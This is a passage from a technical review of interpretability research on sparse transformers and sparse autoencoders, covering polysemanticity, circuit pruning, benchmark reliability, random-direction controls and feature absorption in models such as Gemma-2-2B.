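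This drop could occur even if the tokens had nothing in common. Keeping 64 of 1,024 coordinates makes each one active a sixteenth of the time on average. If a coordinate responded to an arbitrary sixteenth of the tokens it responded to before, its entropy would fall by ln 16, or about 2.8, from 9.4 to 6.6.

A second measure is meant to assess whether the tokens that activate a coordinate most share a meaning. It is the entropy, or spread, of the cosines between each pair of their embeddings. The entropy was lower in the sparse models, at 3.0–3.7 against 4.3–4.4. But unrelated words whose cosines are all near zero would also have low entropy, so a low value is not clear evidence of a shared meaning.

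Interventions give better evidence, but only for coordinates that Takahashi and colleagues chose for their low entropy and labelled by hand. Raising one coordinate made the model continue "Once upon a time" with a story about a power plant and challenging projects, which fits its label, "work". Raising another produced a string of number words.

The limit made the models worse at predicting text. Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token, rose from 11.8 to 15.0 in the 24-layer model with 1,024 coordinates. Doubling the number of coordinates brought perplexity back to 11.6 but did not restore accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy there fell from 56% to 31% with 1,024 coordinates and from 64% to 33% with 2,048, where guessing would give about 25%. These results contradict the paper's description of accuracy on other tasks as largely on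 par with the dense models.

### How a sparse layer can still mix meanings

In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried a softer form of activation sparsity, the softmax linear unit. It multiplies each neuron's reading by that neuron's share in a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares adding up to 1 and gives most of the total to the largest:

output of neuron *i* = *x*ᵢ × exp(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ).

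The readings (4, 1, 1, 1) become about (3.5, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04), so a neuron that stands out keeps most of its value. A feature spread over several neurons loses most of its strength, as when (2, 2, 2, 2) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026), the change increased the share of neurons that respond to a single understandable concept without making the model worse at predicting text.

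But the softmax linear unit shrinks small activations without setting them to zero, and a normalization step then rescales the layer's output, so later layers can still use the shrunken information. As Korznikov and colleagues point out, reduced activity can mask polysemantic neurons instead of eliminating them. Someone who looks only at a neuron's strongest activations would see the readable feature and miss the others.

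A hard limit on the number of active neurons prevents this, because it sets the small activations to exactly zero. But Bricken and colleagues argued in 2023 that training can favor polysemantic neurons even if only one neuron can be active at a time. Superposition is impossible in that case because no two directions are added together, but one neuron can still represent several features.

Suppose 1,000 equally common features occur one at a time, and each calls for a different next word. The layer has 100 neurons that are either on or off, and at most one can be on. If the neurons are monosemantic, 100 features have a neuron each, and no neuron turns on for the other 900. The model predicts the next word perfectly a tenth of the time and otherwise spreads its probability evenly over 900 words. Language models learn by minimizing cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given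 to the correct word, so the average loss is 0.9 × ln 900, or about 6.1. If each neuron instead stands for ten features, the model can always narrow the next word down to ten, and the loss is ln 10, or about 2.3.

This preference depends on the loss. If the model were trained on squared error, a group of *g* features that it can't tell apart would have an average error of 1 − 1/*g*, which is 0 for a single feature, 0.9 for a group of ten and 0.999 for a group of 900. Both layers would then average about 0.90. Bricken and colleagues also note that squared error need not favor the polysemantic solution, but language models are not trained on it.

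The argument holds only if there are more features than neurons. With 1,000 neurons, every feature in the example could have its own neuron, and the loss would be zero.

Having at least as many neurons as features does not guarantee this outcome. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) found neurons with two meanings in such networks. It used a toy model similar to that of Elhage and colleagues, with an added L1 penalty on the activations. At the start, each feature has a small random weight on every neuron. Learning to reconstruct the feature raises each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty lowers every nonzero weight by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero, until each feature depends on a single neuron, usually the one where its initial weight was largest.

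Two features can start with their largest weights on the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and one of them has to move to another neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU in the readout removes the interference and both stay. With *n* features and *m* neurons, there are about *n*²/2 pairs. The chance that a pair starts on the same neuron is 1/*m*, and the signs differ half the time, so we expect about *n*²/(4*m*) shared neurons. For 256 features, that is 64 shared neurons in a network with 256 neurons, and still four in a network with 4,096. Experiments over this range of widths matched the formula well.

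The penalty therefore keeps the accidental mixture in place. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can have the same effect. Their simplest setting favors such mixtures, though. Its features never occur together, so they can share a neuron without interfering, whereas features that sometimes occur together would cancel each other. Its neurons can also take negative values, which lets one neuron represent two features with opposite signs. This isn't possible in an MLP whose neurons can't be negative, like the one in *Sparse Transformer*.

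### Removing connections instead of activity

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models with sparse weights on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the fraction they kept over the first half of training, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also imposed a mild limit on activations, keeping one in four, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of sparse weights.

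If a neuron takes input from only a few places, the network has less opportunity to spread a concept over many neurons. Having few connections also makes the neuron easier to trace.

The main measure in this study is the size of a circuit, the part of a network that performs one task. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string that opened with a single or double quotation mark should close with the same kind. For each task, they proceeded as follows:

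1. Give every node an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, a channel in an attention step, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.
2. Freeze each node that is switched off at its average activation over the training data.
3. Adjust the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on, until the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15 remains.
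4. Count the edges, the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

Circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models with the same loss on ordinary text. Switching off only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary for their tasks as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention step then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. A circuit for nested lists averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. It did, both in the sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting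 how a model handles new inputs is stronger evidence of understanding a circuit than giving its neurons plausible labels.

Circuit size is only indirect evidence of how interpretable neurons are. In the circuit for quotation marks, only some nodes kept a single meaning across the full training data. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though less so than in dense models.

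A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run, because chips multiply solid blocks of numbers more efficiently than blocks with scattered zeros. The researchers do not expect sparse models to match the most capable models, and they had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. Changing the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark then also changed which mark the dense model chose, but the researchers call these results preliminary.

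### Do the small circuits describe the model?

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. Drori measured circuit size by counting nodes, whereas counting edges favors models with few connections. On two of three tasks, the sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third task, choosing between a question mark and a period, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller than on the other tasks.

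Drori then tested whether the circuits were faithful, meaning that they work as the full model does. One test applied the pruning method to a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The method produced a circuit with over 95% accuracy that used about 30 nodes, compared with about ten nodes for the real task of predicting "he" or "she". In another case, a node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.

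The most telling test used sentences with two names, in which the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first person. During pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. On new sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong, so they must have used this shortcut. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, not that sparse training has failed. Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have contributed to the problem.

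Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided pruning by examining one weight at a time. They removed a weight and found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model wrote short computer programs to describe those places, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". To test a program, they put the weight back only where the program applied. The program passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage and putting the weight back everywhere else undid at most 25%.

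About 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed this test reliably on new text. In the fairest comparison, between two of Drori's models with the same architecture and training data, 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. The percentages changed considerably depending on which language model wrote the programs, but the ranking of the models did not. These figures probably understate how many weights have a simple role, because the programs could refer only to nearby tokens and not to meanings.

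Readable weights can also show that a neuron's label is too coarse. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds mostly to numbers, so "numbers" would be a correct label. But the descriptions of its nine nonzero input weights distinguish one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other cases.

### Width, timing and the kind of limit

Removing weights from a network after training has not made it easier to interpret. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019), Jonathan Frankle and David Bau pruned an image classifier and counted the units that matched labelled visual concepts, such as objects and textures. The count stayed about the same until more than 90% of the weights were gone, and fell when accuracy began to fall.

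One possible reason for the difference is when the weights were removed. Pruning starts from a trained dense network and keeps the connections that mattered most to it, including those that served polysemantic neurons. OpenAI's models were trained while the limit on nonzero weights tightened, so training had to rearrange their connections, and a weight set to zero could return if later training made it large enough. Another possible reason is that OpenAI's models were much sparser, keeping one weight in a thousand rather than one in ten.

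Width may matter more. Pruning removes connections from a network but keeps the same number of neurons. Gao and colleagues instead made a model wider while holding the number of nonzero weights constant, which improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller. At a fixed width, making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions.

Width was also the price of readable neurons in *Sparse Transformer*. Across its 35 models, the loss on new text approximately followed

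L = 1.696 × *M*^−0.038 × *K*^−0.015,

where *M* is the number of neurons per dimension of the residual stream. Reducing *K* from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that larger interpretable models are feasible. But the dense model that matched their main model's loss had only an eighth as many neurons per layer, so the full cost of the limit was eight times the width, not 2.3.

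The kind of limit on activations also matters. The softmax linear unit leaves small activations that later layers can use, and an L1 penalty can preserve accidental patterns in the starting weights, while a TopK limit at least guarantees that most neurons contribute nothing. In OpenAI's weight-sparse models, some activation sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between prediction quality and circuit size. Sparse weights also made the residual stream's activations more heavy-tailed, even without a separate limit on activations.

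No study has varied width, timing and the kind of limit separately while scoring neurons the same way. The models released with *Sparse Transformer* could be used for part of this test, because 28 of them have a limit on active neurons and their widths range from 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer. If Bricken and colleagues are right, the narrow models should have polysemantic neurons despite the limit. By the same argument, a width that is enough for children's stories may be too small for a model that must represent law, chemistry and several languages.

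## Do sparse codes of ordinary networks make more sense than other decompositions?

Developers do not train ordinary language models to be sparse, so anyone who wants to interpret one must first choose how to divide its activations into parts. The parts could be neurons, principal components, independent components, random directions or the latents of an SAE. If sparsity makes parts meaningful, people should find SAE latents easier to understand than the alternatives, and changing one latent should change one thing about the model's behavior.

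### Four ways to score meaning

Bricken and colleagues say that in a useful decomposition, people can describe when each part is active, changing a part affects the model in a way that fits the description, and the parts together account for much of what the layer does. No single test covers all three properties, so researchers use several.

The most direct test is to have people read the passages that activate a unit and rate how well a single idea covers them. This is slow, and an SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually rely on automated scores like those for *Sparse Transformer*. For these scores, a language model describes a unit and then predicts when it is active. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, has the model judge 14 new passages for each latent. It cites earlier work in which such judgments correlated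 with human ones.

These scores depend heavily on the mix of passages. *SAEBench* uses four passages that activate the latent and ten random ones, so a judge that always answers "no" is right about 71% of the time. Korznikov and colleagues use 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 that don't, so the same judge would be right half the time. A score of 0.84 is therefore much better in the second test than in the first.

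Sparse probing starts from a concept instead of a latent. Given biographies labelled by profession, researchers find the *k* latents whose average values differ most between, say, nurses and everyone else. They then train a simple classifier on those latents alone. If it is accurate with *k* = 1, a single latent tracks the concept. *SAEBench* has 35 such tasks, covering professions, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics.

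Interventions test whether the model uses a latent. In the RAVEL test, researchers copy the values of some latents from the activation for "Tokyo" into the activation for "Paris". The model should now place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score averages the success rates for changing the chosen attribute and for leaving the others unchanged. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, because it fails completely at the first task and succeeds at the second. At the high end, Karvonen and colleagues report 0.87 for a supervised method that learns its own directions for the task.

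### The first comparisons

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) made the original comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They had a language model describe SAE latents from small language models and, in the same way, four other kinds of directions. Comparing SAEs with these alternatives helps separate the effects of some of the properties that an SAE combines.

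| Decomposition | At right angles? | Selected for sparse coefficients? | More directions than dimensions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single coordinates | Yes | No | No |
| Principal components | Yes | No | No |
| Independent components | After whitening | Indirectly | No |
| Random directions | Nearly | No | Possible |
| SAE latents | Not required | Yes | Yes |

Independent component analysis (ICA) favors coefficients that are mostly close to zero when the data have heavy tails, so it can be used to test something like sparsity without a larger dictionary. Principal component analysis (PCA) can be used to test orthogonality without sparsity.

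SAE latents scored best overall, though their lead shrank in later layers, where ICA came close. Principal components are exactly orthogonal and random directions nearly so, yet both scored lower than SAE latents, so near-orthogonality alone doesn't make directions meaningful. ICA's better scores fit the idea that sparse coefficients help, but ICA and SAEs differ in other ways too. For example, an independent component can be positive or negative, and its positive and negative values can correspond to unrelated patterns, while a ReLU latent has only positive values to describe.

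In the same year, Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and an SAE with 4,096 latents. A human rater scored samples of the neurons and latents on a 14-point rubric without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, and the median latent scored 12.

The difference is very large, and blinding the rater rules out simple favoritism. But there was only one rater, and the SAE had eight times as many units as the layer had neurons. Width alone can make units easier to describe, as it did for the dense layers in *Sparse Transformer*. The tiny model's neurons may also have been unusually crowded, because all its MLP computation had to fit into 512 of them.

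SAE training uses only the activations, not each atom's effect on the model's output. Bricken and colleagues could therefore use these effects as evidence separate from what activated the latents. For example, a latent that is active on legal text should also make legal words more likely.

### Raw coordinates and principal components

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two language models. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, probing with single coordinates of the residual stream was 65% accurate, and every SAE did significantly better. They also included PCA as a baseline, treating each principal component as a latent. PCA reconstructs the activations perfectly, but nearly all of its roughly 2,300 coefficients are nonzero on every token. It would beat every SAE on reconstruction alone, so reconstruction error is useful only for comparing equally sparse codes.

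They also varied the number of active latents from about 20 to 1,000, which tests more directly whether sparsity helps. Sparser SAEs often had latents that were easier to describe, though this may be partly because the test for it is biased towards rarely active units. RAVEL scores were best with more than 400 active latents, well above the usual range of 20 to 200, so too much sparsity made it harder to change one attribute without disturbing others.

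*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) compared the distributions of a unit's values across labelled classes of text. Its separability score is 0 if a unit has the same distribution for every class and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. For 14 classes of encyclopedia entry, the average score was 0.41 for coordinates of Gemma-2-2B's hidden states, 0.62 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.68 for one with about 65,000.

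This score favors rare latents, because it gives a unit a perfect 1 whenever all its activity comes from one class, even if the unit is active on only one text. Better evidence comes from the same study's interventions, in which Fereidouni and colleagues tried to make the model lose one class while keeping the others. When they weakened each unit's value according to how typical that value was of the target class, SAE latents were more precise than coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set the selected units to zero, SAE latents were more precise in only 19 of 40. The latents were therefore more useful, but apparently not because each one belonged to a single class, since switching off such a latent would have removed only that class.

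Both studies compared SAEs with coordinates of the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary. The neurons inside the MLP would have been the strongest baseline.

### Random directions and untrained networks

A dictionary with tens of thousands of latents might contain describable ones even if its directions were wrong. To find out, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and hampered some of them in one of three ways:

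- A frozen decoder keeps every atom at its random starting direction, while the encoder learns as usual.
- A soft-frozen decoder lets the atoms move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- A frozen encoder keeps the readout vectors random, so the SAE learns only its thresholds and its atoms.

The best hampered SAE on each test scored close to the fully trained one: 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing with RAVEL. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing these tests does not show that an SAE has found meaningful directions.

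But these three scores do not all come from the same control. The following results are for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents. Random atoms can point in any direction, or they can follow the overall spread of the real activations.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
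| Frozen decoder, any direction | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Frozen decoder, matched spread | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder, which matched the trained SAE at editing, is only partly random. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting direction can be 0.8 times that direction plus 0.6 times a learned direction. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the random part is almost orthogonal to any given feature, so the atom can have a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature. The closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen atom has almost no chance of matching an arbitrary feature exactly, but a partial match may be enough for an edit.

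The frozen decoders did much worse at editing than the trained SAE. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, and the trained SAE scored 0.22 above that, compared with about 0.06 for the frozen decoders. The trained SAE was also clearly better at probing with five latents, with an error rate of 15%, while the controls had error rates of 20–28%.

Probing with one latent is less favorable to the trained SAE. Single coordinates on this layer reached an accuracy of 0.65, and the frozen decoders improved on that by roughly a quarter to three fifths as much as the trained SAE did. The frozen encoder did no better than the coordinates. On layer 19 the trained SAE's lead in probing was larger, at 0.81 against 0.76 for the best control. Editing was not useful for comparing SAEs on that layer, because even the trained SAE scored only 0.51, about the same as doing nothing.

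It makes sense that an SAE with random atoms can have describable latents, because descriptions and probes depend only on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and in the frozen-decoder SAEs it is trained freely. Freezing the encoder is a harder test of descriptions, and only about 30% of latents then scored above 0.7, which is still notable for randomly chosen readout vectors. A likely reason is that the model gives similar texts similar activations, so inputs that score very high on almost any readout tend to have something in common.

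In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used a different control, keeping the ordinary SAE but randomizing the language model's weights. In many settings, the SAEs' latents were about as easy to describe as those from trained models. A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still differ between words, so an SAE can find a latent for "Tuesday" that a judge can describe perfectly. High average scores may therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned to compute.

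### Models with known features

Better tests use features that the network must compute and that researchers can check. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used models that predict moves in chess and Othello. The chess model learned only from the written records of 16 million games, without board positions, yet 99.8% of its predicted moves are legal. To predict legal moves this reliably, it has to keep track of the pieces, so facts such as "there is a knight on f3" are good candidates for its features.

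For each fact about the board, the researchers found the latent that matched it best, as measured by the F1 score, which falls when a latent misses positions or responds to wrong ones. They called the average of these best scores over all facts coverage. SAEs reached a coverage of 0.48 on the trained chess model and 0.11 on a network with random weights. The random control scored much lower, as it should, so the latents reflected something that the model had learned and that individual words don't reveal.

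But 0.48 is still low. A latent that never responded wrongly but missed two thirds of the relevant positions would score 0.5. Linear probes reached 0.98, so the activations did contain the information. The comparison favors the probes, because they learn from labelled positions and the SAE does not. The model may also represent the board using different features from those on the researchers' list. Even so, someone using the SAE to check whether the model represents the knight's position would often get the wrong answer.

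Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used a task that earlier researchers had traced through GPT-2. For example, given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to predict "Mary". It does this by passing along the names, their positions and which name occurs twice. Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary for these properties from labelled sentences. They then edited the properties with this dictionary and with several SAEs, and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly.

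The SAEs had interpretable latents for the task but controlled the model less well than the supervised dictionary. SAEs with frozen random directions did much worse than trained ones. Setting aside the soft-frozen decoder, this agrees with the results on Gemma, where the fully frozen atoms were also poor at editing. So training an SAE's directions produces something useful, even though it barely shows in the descriptions.

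### Why the scores disagree

A latent gets a good description score if its activity follows any pattern that a language model can describe. There are many such patterns, and an untrained network preserves some of them. A good probe score is also easy to get with a large dictionary, because the probe can use the best of tens of thousands of latents. In the chess and GPT-2 tests, the researchers choose in advance a feature that the network has to compute. The result of an edit also depends on the atoms.

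Some of the disagreement comes from faults in the tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the measures in *SAEBench*, partly by scoring the same SAE five times. For probing with one latent, a difference between two single scores is reliable only if it is at least 0.035. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 in the frozen-direction experiment is smaller than that. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which lowers the threshold, but the gap was not statistically significant in their own test either. The similar scores may therefore partly reflect a noisy test.

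Chanin also generated artificial activations from 16,384 known directions and trained 35 SAEs on them. Probing with one latent per feature did fairly well, as its scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely an SAE's atoms matched the true directions. But probing stops distinguishing good SAEs from better ones long before their atoms fully match the true directions. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE was over 99% accurate, while the average cosine between its atoms and the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across SAEs.

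Two of the intervention tests did worse. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that confuses two properties, such as profession and gender, and tries to correct it by switching off the latents for gender. A perfect dictionary, with the true directions and exactly the right coefficients, scored lower on this test than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents for one class and checks that a classifier can still recognize the others. On a real language model, when the test switched off 50 or more latents, scores fell as the SAEs trained. Chanin advises against using either test. Changing something inside the model is therefore not enough to make a test trustworthy.

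Chanin could not check automated interpretability or RAVEL in this way, because artificial features have no meaning to describe and no language model behind them to edit. Automated interpretability, the score that comes closest to measuring whether latents mean something to people, therefore has no validation against known features. It is repeatable, though, with a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004 over five runs.

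The choice of test also matters when comparing SAEs. Chanin measured how closely the tests agreed on rankings. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.44 for very different SAEs, but only 0.08, close to no agreement, for four variants of one design. A claim that one kind of SAE is slightly more interpretable than another may therefore depend on which test the developers ran.

An SAE's description score may not match how well it can control the model, even when both measurements are sound. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared their description scores with how well they could steer the model. They steered by adding a latent's atom to the activation while the model was writing. A judge then rated whether the text expressed the latent's concept, still followed the instructions and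 read fluently.

The rank correlation was about 0.30, so in a random pair of SAEs, the one with better descriptions also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs and disappeared for those with many active latents. Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed how confident the model was about its next word. This greatly improved steering, but the correlation between steering and description scores among these latents was about zero.

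SAEs have also shown little advantage in practical classification. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes under four difficult conditions: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Interpretable latents should help most in such cases, because a classifier with little reliable data benefits from having the right concepts available. But adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results. The latents may still be meaningful, since a classifier can work well on directions that no one understands.

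### Neurons as a rival dictionary

The case for SAEs assumes that neurons are too tangled to use. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this by looking for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences such as "The athlete that the managers", where the next verb must be "like", not "likes". For each kind of unit, they ranked the units by their estimated effect on the choice between the two forms, kept the highest-ranked ones and replaced the others with their average values. If a small circuit still produced the right verb form, the task was sparse in those units.

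Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output. Arora and colleagues instead used the values of the neurons inside the MLP, before the layer combines them into that output. The resulting circuits were about 100 times smaller, which removed much of the SAEs' advantage.

The remaining gap depended on how the researchers estimated each unit's effect. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's value in steps between two versions of the sentence, such as singular and plural, and averages how sensitive the model's answer is to that unit at each step. This is slow, and the estimates can be noisy in deep networks. A newer method, RelP, replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones that give the same result on the current input, so it needs only one backward pass through the network. The researchers used this simplified model only to rank the units, then tested the circuits in the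 original model. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results, which is close to the number of units the SAEs needed.

Neurons also capture a layer's activations completely, an advantage that circuit size does not measure. An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so an SAE circuit may need an extra part for whatever the SAE misses, and no one can interpret that part.

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with a large effect and picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing the value of one neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state. Other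 researchers had used transcoders that span several layers to find similar groups in a different model.

The results weaken the claim that researchers always need a new set of directions, but they do not show that each neuron has one meaning. A neuron that matters for verb agreement can also matter for many unrelated tasks. Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by hand, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The connections are even harder to interpret, because they needed about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 most important neurons to preserve 80% of the effect on verb choice.

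*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that MLP neurons are nearly as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoder features. MLP neurons are also called key-value memories because each one detects a pattern in its input, the key, and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, the value. The neurons that Bricken and colleagues rated may therefore have been unusually hard to interpret.

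Because of these fixed vectors, an MLP's output has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, as it did in *Sparse Transformer*. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons per layer and a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so each layer already contains an overcomplete dictionary with 3.5 atoms per dimension. Unlike an SAE's coefficients, most of these neurons' values are not exactly zero. The circuits are still sparse because few neurons matter for a given choice.

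Neurons don't provide a ready-made dictionary for reading the residual stream itself. For MLPs, Arora and colleagues recommend comparing any new sparse dictionary with the neurons first.

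## When does seeking sparsity produce the wrong features?

An SAE can learn the wrong directions even when a network's features are sparse and their directions are exactly orthogonal, which rules out interference. Training rewards sparse codes that reconstruct the activations well, and the true features do not always give the sparsest code.

In the two-feature rotation example, the wrong axes had a lower L1 penalty only if the features often occurred together. When one feature never occurs without the other, even a few inputs containing both are enough to give the wrong axes a lower penalty.

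### When one feature implies another

Say a language model represents "this word starts with S" along (1, 0) and "this word is *short*" along (0, 1), each with a coefficient of 1 when present. The word "short" starts with S, so its activation is (1, 1), while that of other S words is (1, 0). With the true atoms, "short" needs two active latents, and their coefficients have an L1 norm of 2. But an SAE can replace the second atom with (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two directions, and switch the first latent off for "short". The second latent then reconstructs (1, 1) exactly with a coefficient of √2, which lowers the L1 norm to about 1.41.

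| Input | Activation | Coefficients with the true atoms | L1 | Coefficients with the altered atom | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other S words | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| "short" | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this feature absorption, because the narrow atom absorbs the direction of the broad feature. A one-pass encoder can produce it by using (1, −1) as the first latent's readout vector, which gives 1 for other S words and 0 for "short".

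Training can reach this solution gradually from the true dictionary. Suppose we add δ times the broad direction to the narrow atom and rescale the atom to length 1. The coefficients for "short" become 1 − δ and √(1 + δ²), and the reconstruction stays exact. Their sum falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to √2 at δ = 1. Chanin and colleagues prove a version without rescaling, where the sum falls from 2 to 1.

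The learned atoms have a cosine of 0.71, even though the true directions have a cosine of 0. A researcher who measured only the atoms would wrongly conclude that the network stores these features in overlapping directions. Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem does not rule this out, because it requires examples of every combination of features, and "short" never occurs without "starts with S".

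Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE learned all four directions. When one feature occurred only together with a second, broader feature, the SAE absorbed the broader feature's direction into the narrower feature's atom. It still learned the two unrelated features correctly.

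Seeking sparsity can distort features even when they don't form a strict hierarchy. When the narrow feature occurred without the broad one 5% of the time, the latent for the broad feature was still active on inputs containing both, but its coefficient was 0.67 instead of 1.

### A latent that misses "short"

The example with "short" comes from Gemma-2-2B. Chanin and colleagues examined Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma models. In one SAE, which has about 16,000 latents, of which 59 are active on an average token, latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S. It is active on most such words but not on "short", where latent 1085 is active instead. Latent 1085 responds to variants of that one word, such as "SHORT".

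The researchers trained a linear probe to find the direction for "starts with S". The atom of latent 1085 has a cosine of 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the activation as latent 6510 does.

To test whether the model uses this component, they prompted it for the first letter of "short" and set individual latents to zero. Zeroing latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other latent. When they repeated the test after removing the probe's direction from latent 1085, zeroing it had no significant effect, so the model had been relying on the absorbed S component.

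Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates it, since it counts only cases where the main latents are inactive and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. The measure also relies on an intervention that works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because after that the model has already moved the information about the letter to another token. Karvonen and colleagues therefore dropped the intervention and instead compared the latents' contributions along the probe's direction.

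The exceptions are hard to notice. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent that is active on 95% of words starting with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. Its description would be "words starting with S", and an automated interpretability test would rarely include one of the exceptions. Such gaps matter most when someone uses a latent to detect something, such as deceptive behavior, and needs it to catch every case.

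### Splitting one feature into many

A general latent can also disappear entirely. A small SAE may have one latent for punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate latents for commas, periods and question marks and none for punctuation in general. Researchers call this feature splitting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) points out that the network may still use the general concept, whose direction is now only a component of each specific atom.

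Some splits are harmless. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. A researcher can easily find both and combine them.

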